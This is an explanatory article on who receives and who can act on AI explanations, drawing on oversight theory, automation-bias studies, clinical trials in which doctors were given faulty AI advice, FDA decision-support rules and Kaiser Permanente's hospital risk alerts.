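# Who should receive an AI system's explanations, and who should act on them

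## The parties to an AI explanation and how to tell whether errors get caught

An AI explanation is an account of why an artificial intelligence system produced a particular output. It can be a heatmap (colours laid over an image to mark the regions that mattered most), a stated reason, a list of cited evidence, or a chain of thought (the reasoning text a language model writes before it answers or acts). The research field that develops these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It exists because nobody can understand most modern systems by inspecting their inner workings, yet hospitals, banks, courts and online platforms use their outputs to make decisions about people. One hope is that people who see why a system reached its answer will notice when the answer is wrong.

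A loan application shows why it matters who receives an explanation and who can act on it. Suppose a bank's machine-learning system rates an applicant as high-risk because of an unpaid debt that belongs to a stranger with the same name. The clerk at the counter sees the score and the reason for it, and might well suspect a mix-up, but cannot approve a loan against the score. Senior staff wrote the rule that high-risk applicants are refused and could make an exception, but they never look at individual cases. The applicant would spot the error at once, but receives a letter that gives no reason. The wrong decision therefore stands, even though the bank has a clear and accurate explanation of it.

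### Recipient and actor

The recipient is the person or program that gets the explanation. The actor is the person or program able to stop, change or reverse the decision. The two are easy to confuse because in many everyday cases they are the same. For example, a driver who asks a phone for a route both sees the suggestion and decides whether to take it.

In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues made a similar distinction. They objected to calling a system "interpretable" without naming the person who is supposed to interpret it, and they listed six roles around any machine-learning system. Creators build or own the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs. Executors make decisions informed by those outputs, and decision-subjects are affected by those decisions. Data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners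 audit or investigate it. Their scenarios include phone routes and bank loans. In the loan scenario, customer-facing employees are operators and senior employees are executors, because the customer-facing employees only communicate a decision whose logic others have settled.

Operator and executor correspond roughly to recipient and actor. For a system that advises doctors, Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor was the doctor, who answers for the treatment, or the patient, who makes the final decision about it. Defining the actor by power avoids this dispute, because the doctor and the patient can each stop the treatment and are therefore both actors. The remaining question is which of them saw the system's reasons.

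*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, argues that many explanation methods display information about a model without specifying who should use it, for what purpose, or which parts of the system that person may change. Its example is a domain expert who wants to enforce a safety constraint but lacks the authority to retrain the model. People in that position can still tell somebody. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), a study of what users do with the information a system gives them, found that their actions often involved contacting another person. Escalation, which means passing a case to someone with more time, knowledge or authority, is the usual way for an explanation to get from a recipient without power to an actor.

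### Who the recipients are and what they want

End users work with the output, like a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis or a programmer reading suggested code. They want to know, often in a hurry, whether to accept that particular output. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) calls the professionals in this group expert users. The output does not affect them directly, but they may be legally and morally accountable for its consequences.

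Affected persons, such as the patient, the mortgage applicant or the prisoner, usually don't use the system themselves, because an expert uses it and deals with them. Some of them want to know what to change to get a favorable decision next time. A counterfactual explanation can help them by stating what difference in the facts, such as a higher income, would have changed the outcome. Someone who thinks the decision was a mistake is in a harder position. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes the relationship as adversarial, since the applicant assumes there was an error and the institution may have reason to hide one, for fear of losing trust or being held liable. Tomsett and colleagues raise a more defensible reason to withhold information, that an applicant who understands the scoring too well could game it.

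The explanation may also be the wrong kind. XAI methods describe how a model reached its output, for example which features carried the most weight. McDermid and colleagues point out that these methods do not supply good reasons that would justify the decision to the person it affects. Participants in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, raised the same problem, and one added that people cannot properly use a right to contest without assistance.

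An overseer is assigned to check an AI system's outputs rather than use them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist or emergency doctor who reads the scan with the software's help is its user. A senior radiologist who audits the resulting diagnoses and a clinical safety officer who watches for a slow decline in the software's accuracy are overseers. One person can be both, such as a treating radiologist who overrides an output and also reports a pattern of errors to the hospital. Overseers use explanations, along with logs, confidence estimates and outside benchmarks, to decide which outputs to question.

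An automated monitor is a program, often another AI model, that does this checking. Tomsett and colleagues expected that machines might eventually fill some of their six roles, and *XABPs* (2025), a paper on autonomous business processes, lists AI agents among the recipients of explanations. A monitor can read every case without tiring, but explanations help it only to the extent that they are faithful, meaning they reflect what actually produced the output.

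Developers and auditors mostly read explanations later, and they look at many cases together. Developers want to find faults, and they can retrain the model. Auditors, regulators and courts want to establish whether the system complied with the law and who is liable for harm. For this kind of work, Tomsett and colleagues set the demanding condition that an explanation regenerated later should be identical to the one given at the time. Readers can still differ over the same record. *Explanation for Whom?* starts from a developer and a regulator who disagree about whether a feature-attribution plot, a chart of how much each input contributed to an output, explains anything.

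Researchers disagree about how far to trust such lists of roles. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises them as too coarse and too static. For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, and all but two had experience in more than one role. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Interviewees wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and they wanted access to an engineer or vendor they trusted. All 18 were mid-career or senior and held postgraduate degrees, so the findings may not apply to loan applicants.

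The lists are still useful for showing whose needs are poorly met. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) described users as barely represented in the explainability literature. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 end users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Of the end users, 28% thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The survey measured satisfaction, though, and more satisfied readers may not catch more errors.

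### What it takes to correct a wrong output

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask when human oversight of an AI system reduces risk. They give four conditions, and the overseer must meet all of them to a degree that suits the context.

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, through a working stop button, say, or the right to overrule a recommendation. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
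- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which risk is imminent and which action would avert it.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on a course and follow through. Lack of sleep undermines it, and so does a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist overseer of university admissions could have power, knowledge and self-control in full and use them to make the outcome worse.

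On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also exactly what makes a person morally responsible, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that nobody is to blame for a miss they lacked the knowledge or the power to prevent.

Explanations help people understand an AI system's decisions but don give them any more power over those decisions. In the bank example, the clerk understands the decision but has no power over it, and the senior staff who have that power don't understand it. Although several people are close to the decision, none of them can oversee it effectively.

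Sterz and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that an end user makes a good overseer. A hiring manager, for example, may have to pick the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Requiring a written report for every override can also weaken oversight, because people who cannot think of a good justification may let a doubtful output pass. A dedicated overseer avoids the hiring manager's conflict but probably knows less about the individual case.

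All of this assumes that somebody has a chance to intervene. AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, offer fewer such chances. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every message, she loses the benefit of having the agent, but periodically reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to protect what she cares about. The paper proposes that she set rules, limits and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect the logs and the agent's justifications and revise the rules. Much of her intervention would then come before the agent acts, and she would use most of its explanations to improve the rules for later work.

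### How checks fail and where the blame goes

Overreliance, also called automation bias, is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour rather than a feeling. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole has overrelied, even if they knew enough to reject it. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct advice.

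Judging a check requires two numbers. The hit rate is the share of errors it catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. The hit rate alone is not enough, because a reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error but be useless.

Overreliance is more likely when a system is good. Sterz and colleagues explain that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work, and that a long period without problems can produce what psychologists call learned carelessness. People are then no longer checking when a rare error occurs.

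Diffusion of responsibility can arise when several people or programs could check a decision, because each has reason to leave the checking to another. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they wrote out the oversight arrangements for an AI hiring system in which two people both formally held the position of overseer.

After a failure, the person nearest the machine may take the blame whether or not they could have prevented it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, and the system appears sound.

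One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They had plenty of power to act, but this misleading information led them to conclude that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers reported human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

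Writers on AI have described newer examples of people who take the blame for a system's output. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who is blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's recommendation of a medicine that the patient should not take. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes an operator who is blamed for approving an emergency triage category that they had no means to check.

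These are illustrations, but there is also some experimental evidence. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments about a two-member bank lending team that had made a harmful mistake, where nothing indicated which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as that human.

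A person with no real choice, however, may feel less responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI aid left them with six, four, two or one of six possible responses, and every response in the last emergency led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, but those with two felt as responsible as those with six. If the lending result also applies to supervisors like these, an operator who can only approve will feel little responsibility but get extra blame. This is a guess, because the two set-ups were rather different and nobody in either had anything real at stake.

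### Counting the errors caught

For an error to get corrected, several things have to go right in sequence. Gaube and colleagues list them as preconditions: the relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly, and then has to be able to intervene by a means that is feasible in the circumstances. A simple chain turns this into arithmetic:

**share of errors caught = share of cases reviewed × chance the explanation shows a sign of the error × chance the reader notices × chance the reader acts in time**

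Each factor applies only to the errors that got through the step before it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A system makes 10,000 decisions, and 100 of them are wrong. In one arrangement, the end user reviews every decision. The explanations show a sign of trouble for 60 of the 100 errors. The user notices the sign in 30% of those 60 cases, or 18, and acts in time on 80% of the cases noticed. The share of errors caught is therefore 1 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144, or about 14 of the 100.

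In the other arrangement, an automated monitor reads everything first. It flags 85 of the 100 errors (a hit rate of 85%) and 99 of the 9,900 correct decisions (a false alarm rate of 1%), so staff have 184 cases to review. They confirm 90% of the flagged errors and act in time on 95% of those, so they catch about 73 errors.

| | User reviews everything | Monitor flags, staff review |
|---|---|---|
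| Cases a person reads | 10,000 | 184 |
| Errors among those cases | 100 | 85 |
| Errors the person recognises | 18 | about 77 |
| Errors corrected | about 14 | about 73 |
| Errors missed | about 86 | about 27 |

The staff read under 2% of the cases, but those cases contain 85% of the errors. A random sample of 184 cases would contain about two errors. When a monitor chooses which cases people see, the first factor in the chain has to be the share of errors that reach review rather than the share of cases.

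With these invented figures, getting the user to notice more signs of error helps more than improving the explanation. If the explanation showed a sign of every error, the user would catch 24 errors instead of 14. If the explanation stayed imperfect but the user noticed every sign, the user would catch 48. The monitor's hit rate is 85%, but with the same staff behind it, any rate above about 17% would still catch more errors than the user does. If the staff have no authority to reverse a decision, however, their last factor is zero and no errors are caught, whatever the monitor flags.

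In practice the factors affect one another, and the chance of noticing an error is the least stable of them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking a majority vote of several students made this worse, because when each person is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. In the invented example, the user faces errors at a rate of 1%, while 46% of the cases in the queue for the staff behind the monitor are errors, so the staff have good reason to stay alert. Sorting cells is not the same as reading explanations, but the direction of the effect favours putting a filter in front of the human reader and keeping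 false alarms down. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the staff would have 580 cases to read, and only about one in seven would be a real error.

Using both arrangements together would catch few additional errors. If the user and monitor caught errors independently, they would catch about 77 together, four more than the monitor and staff alone, but this would require another 10,000 reviews. Even that gain assumes that the user keeps checking as carefully as before, which diffusion of responsibility makes doubtful.

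The chain leaves out two problems. First, reviewers can reverse correct decisions. A user who did this to 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions would create 99 new errors while removing 14. Second, the chain treats all errors alike, although an arrangement that catches 73 trivial errors and misses a fatal one is hardly a success. Outside an invented example, nobody knows in advance how many errors there are to find, so a hit rate is meaningful only when an investigator has planted the errors or established the right answers by other means.

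Five questions apply to any arrangement, whether in a hospital or on a coding platform. Who sees the explanation? Who can act on it? What share of the errors gets caught? How many hours does review take, and how many correct outputs does it delay or spoil? Who is responsible for a missed error, and did that person have the knowledge and power to prevent it?

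## Doctors shown the reasons behind a faulty diagnosis

Most diagnostic software gives its suggestion, and any reasons for it, to the doctor or nurse treating the patient. The same person decides what to do, so nobody has to escalate anything, and they can also examine the patient and ask questions. If explanations help people catch errors anywhere, they should help here.

### The JAMA experiment

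Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues tested this in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat inpatients in 13 US states. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a condition in which the lungs cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen. Each one gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways).

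The clinicians worked on two cases without AI, which gave a baseline. In six further cases, they also saw an AI model's rating for each disease. In three of these, the ratings came from a standard model, and in the other three they came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and another leaned towards heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see each rating with an explanation, which was a heatmap over the X-ray. The other 231 saw only the ratings.

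| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models. That difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment does not rule out a fairly useful effect. However, the heatmaps were also associated with a gain of 1.5 points when the model was sound. If they worked as a warning, they should make much more difference when the model is wrong than when it is right, and there is little sign of that.

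According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the biased models did harm mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have. This lowered specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly cleared of it.

### Why the heatmap failed as a warning

The heatmaps did contain evidence of the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density is a sign of age and has no bearing on whether someone has pneumonia, so the model was plainly using the wrong information.

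To benefit from the explanation, a clinician had to know that the colours marked what had influenced the rating, not where the disease was. They then had to notice that the coloured area was irrelevant, conclude that the rating was worthless, and disregard it. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. Many had no reason to suspect a problem, since 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

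Even clinicians better trained to read heatmaps would have got limited help from them. A heatmap shows where in the image the model found its evidence, but clinicians have to guess what the evidence was, and it isn't obvious that the model is using bone density to estimate age. The diagnosis can also be right when the reason for it is bad, since plenty of 80-year-olds with respiratory failure do have pneumonia. A clinician who recognizes the bad reason therefore learns only to ignore the model's rating, and then has to make the diagnosis unaided, which these clinicians did with 73% accuracy.

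### What vignettes cannot show

The clinicians were answering a web survey, so they couldn't order another test, ask a colleague or wait to see whether a treatment worked, and no patient suffered if they were wrong. Half of their AI-assisted cases used a biased model, a far higher proportion than a hospital would probably tolerate for long.

Some of these differences would tend to reduce errors and others to increase them. Real stakes may make clinicians more careful, but Rohan Khera of Yale University and his co-authors argued in an editorial published with the study, and quoted by AuntMinnie, that the time pressures of clinical work would probably make the errors worse. Rare faults are also easier to miss, as in the cell-sorting experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed.

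The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and experience seems to protect doctors from wrong suggestions, though only partly. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, it was 82.3% and 45.5%.

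*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that clinicians would learn a faulty system's habits over weeks of use. In the study, physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The treatment results were enough to show that all the patients responded equally, but the physicians struggled to learn this.

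### Wrong advice from language models

The 2023 *JAMA* result concerns image models with heatmaps, a crude form of explanation. Language models give reasons in ordinary medical prose that a doctor can follow without special training. Several trials in 2025 and 2026 tested what happens when the advice is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free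 recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the model.

The average for the group given errors includes three cases in which the advice was sound, so the loss on the three flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points. But the trial had no group working without AI. Some of the gap may reflect good advice that the group given errors didn't receive, and the trial cannot show how much worse physicians did with bad advice than they would have done without AI. It does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect them from being misled.

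*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without help from an AI assistant. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales. In the others, it ran unseen in the background. The doctors submitted up to three diagnoses per case, and these included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

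When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it listed the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of cases. Doctors who could not see it did so in 38.8%, because a case that leads a model to a wrong answer often misleads doctors too. The suggestion could therefore account for only the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant with so few doctors. Studies that count every agreement with a wrong answer as overreliance will overstate the problem. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

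### Step-by-step reasoning and citations

The form of the explanation also affects doctors' accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a bare diagnosis, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above those without AI and 7.2 points above those given a bare diagnosis.

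Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 30.4% of the time after reading the reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time after a bare answer, depending on whether the few words around it were accurate. With the list, they gave its wrong first choice 63.3% or 80.0% of the time. So the reasoning didn't make wrong answers easier to catch than no explanation did, although the list may have made them harder to catch.

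GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare answer, so part of the benefit came from the radiologists with the reasoning getting better advice. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still found a benefit from the reasoning. Another analysis included only cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. It found no significant advantage, but it left out the cases where the format could matter most. With step-by-step reasoning, the model was wrong on only four of the 20 cases, so the 30.4% depends heavily on which four they were.

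Citations look more promising, because the doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and displays the textbook or guideline passages behind each answer (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

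CORA gave a wrong answer on 48 occasions when the physician had started with the right one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that none of the passages supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they judged that at least one did. The passages could not truly have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that many covered the right disease or drug but lacked the fact that would settle the question.

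The physicians had reason to be swayed. CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters found a supporting passage, and 65.8% of the time on the others. Apparent support is a good clue on average, but it fails in the cases where an error most needs catching. However, the samples are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read the passages generously, so their ratings may be partly a result of being persuaded rather than a cause.

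The models in these trials are much weaker than those of late 2026, so their error rates are out of date. Doctors' responses to AI errors have probably changed less.

### Withholding the doubtful answers

Another approach is to hide the model's prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Several of the researchers behind the *JAMA* experiment tested this in a follow-up, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), in which 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. On the conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. When the software hid those predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you", accuracy was 55%.

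Hiding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians working alone failed to treat 31% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 41% when they saw wrong predictions and 42% when the software withheld them. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had all ticked a box to confirm that it was not.

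This was also close to a best case, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, and a hospital wouldn't have those. A program that flags only possible mistakes, like the AI Consult system in Kenyan clinics, has the same difficulty identifying the right cases.

### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory for such mixed results, which is that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Laying out the system's reasoning is not enough if the reader still can't tell whether the conclusion is true.

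A maze can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a suggested route by tracing it to see whether it crosses a wall. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, but these studies found conditions in which they did. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they stand to gain from it.

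In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

**chance the answer is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the error > effort of checking**

Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor would give up 200 minutes to prevent a certain error. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases and its explanation exposes half of those errors, checking is worth up to 5 minutes per case (200 × 0.05 × 0.5). If the model's error rate falls to 1%, checking is worth only 1 minute, and a busy doctor who needs 3 minutes to do it properly will reasonably stop. At that error rate, an explanation that exposed 90% of the errors in 30 seconds would still be worth reading, because the limit would be 1.8 minutes. This calculation leaves out the patient, who bears most of the harm from an error and might want the doctor to check for longer.

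The theory fits the hospital experiments fairly well. A heatmap on a chest X-ray takes effort to interpret and cannot confirm a diagnosis. A cited passage is easy to read but may settle only part of the question, and a doctor who has checked that part can easily feel they have checked all of it. A 2026 review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, likewise reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

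Fok and Weld doubt that the success with mazes can be extended to most tasks. They argue that in most tasks the AI's answer cannot be easily verified, whatever the method of explanation. This is often true of diagnosis, since the truth may emerge only after a biopsy or days of treatment. A doctor can, however, check a warning that two drugs interact by looking it up in the drug's labelling. Another option is to show the evidence without the AI's verdict, though this is more useful to professional fact-checkers than to most doctors.

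### The American rule that relies on the doctor's review

US law exempts some medical software from regulation on the condition that a professional can check its reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and these can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four criteria, and software has to meet all of them:

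1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

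The FDA recommends that developers meet the independent-review criterion by stating the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. The software should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient and identify any that are missing. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

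In one of the FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for advanced kidney disease can meet the criterion if it names the practice guidelines it follows and shows how the patient meets the guidelines' conditions. In another, software that uses the written mammogram report to suggest follow-up fails because its developer does not adequately disclose the inputs or the key variables behind a recommendation, although it does say that the algorithm learned from 100,000 cases.

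Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption either, because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time for an independent review. In its guidance, the agency also cites automation bias, which it notes gets worse under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device, whether it goes to the treating doctor or to a dedicated nursing team. Any software that advises patients directly is also a device, even if they can check its recommendations.

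The *JAMA* model read chest X-rays, so it would have counted as a device, and not been exempt, however well it explained its recommendations. The experiment still tested the assumption behind the exemption, that a clinician who sees the basis for a recommendation will not rely on it too heavily.

The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and corrected it on January 29. One change moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington considers the overall approach to urgent decisions unchanged and notes that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), another law firm, McDermott Will & Schulte, expects the revision to let more products reach the market without FDA review.

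Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They add that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

There is a good case for the rule. A program that matches a patient's record to a published guideline does much the same job as a reference book, and reviewing every such program would delay useful tools. The treating doctor knows the patient and can disregard the advice. The exemption does not cover image analysis or emergencies, where a doctor has the least chance of checking the advice, and the kidney example requires the sort of evidence Fok and Weld would favour. Assistance also did more good than harm overall in the CORA study, with almost five wrong answers corrected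 for each right answer abandoned.

The criterion's main weakness is that it concerns what the software is intended to enable. A developer does not have to show that doctors catch a given share of the software's errors, and the guidance says only that some developers may need to test whether users can understand the basis for its recommendations. Much of the recommended information describes the system in general. A doctor can read that a model performed well in a large validation study and still not know whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Citations do concern the individual case, but doctors in the CORA study most often gave up a right answer when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues want evaluations to report separately how clinicians perform when the system is wrong, which the exemption does not require.

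The rule also affects who answers for a mistake. The FDA does not review exempt software before it reaches the hospital, so the doctor may be the first person outside the company and the hospital to question a recommendation. The law expects doctors to rely on their own judgment, which makes it easy to blame them if they follow bad advice. They could have refused the advice, but Sterz and colleagues hold that responsibility also requires knowledge, and showing doctors a reason does not guarantee that they have it.

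## Hospital risk alerts sent to a dedicated nursing team

The doctors in the diagnostic trials already had the patient's case in front of them, but on a hospital ward, a patient can get worse over several hours while the staff are busy with others. By the time anyone notices, the patient may need intensive care. Early warning systems try to prevent this by calculating each patient's risk from the electronic health record and raising an alert when the risk is high.

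A hospital risk alert system automatically monitors patients rather than another AI system. It is meant to catch cases where staff fail to notice that a patient is deteriorating. People then have to deal with the software's own errors, which are false alarms and missed patients.

Kaiser Permanente, which owns 21 hospitals in Northern California, sends its risk alerts to remote nurses whose job is to handle them. It hides the risk scores from the doctors and nurses on the ward.

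### How a Kaiser alert reaches the doctor

Kaiser calls its system the Advance Alert Monitor. Escobar and colleagues (2020) described and evaluated it in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An alert passes through six steps:

1. Every hour, the software calculates each ward patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. Deteriorating means dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care.
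2. If the risk reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse working remotely gets an alert.
3. The remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital.
4. The rapid-response nurse carries out a structured assessment and contacts the patient's physician.
5. The physician decides what to do. The options include a rescue protocol, which can mean an early move to intensive care, and an urgent consultation about palliative care.
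6. The remote nurse keeps following the patient's record and checks that the hospital staff are keeping to the program's standards.

The score comes from a logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors. Kaiser's researchers built the model from 649,418 past hospitalizations, of which 19,153 involved a deterioration. It uses laboratory results, vital signs, neurological status, other illnesses and the time the patient has spent in hospital. This type of model is fairly easy to explain, because an analyst can work out how much each factor added to the score. Kaiser still chose not to show ward staff the score or the reasons for it.

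It had tried the opposite first. In a pilot at two hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on their electronic dashboards, updated every six hours. When Kaiser expanded the program, it took these displays away and put a remote nurse between the software and the response team, as Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020) describe in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*

Kaiser sent its alerts to a dedicated nursing team because of alert fatigue, in which staff get so many false alarms that they stop reacting to them. Escobar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Bedoya and colleagues automated a standard warning score. Clinicians complained of excessive alerts, ward nurses largely ignored the score, and neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care changed. Kaiser's alerts carried the same risk because, by the model's estimate, 92 of every 100 patients exactly at the threshold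 will not deteriorate within the next 12 hours.

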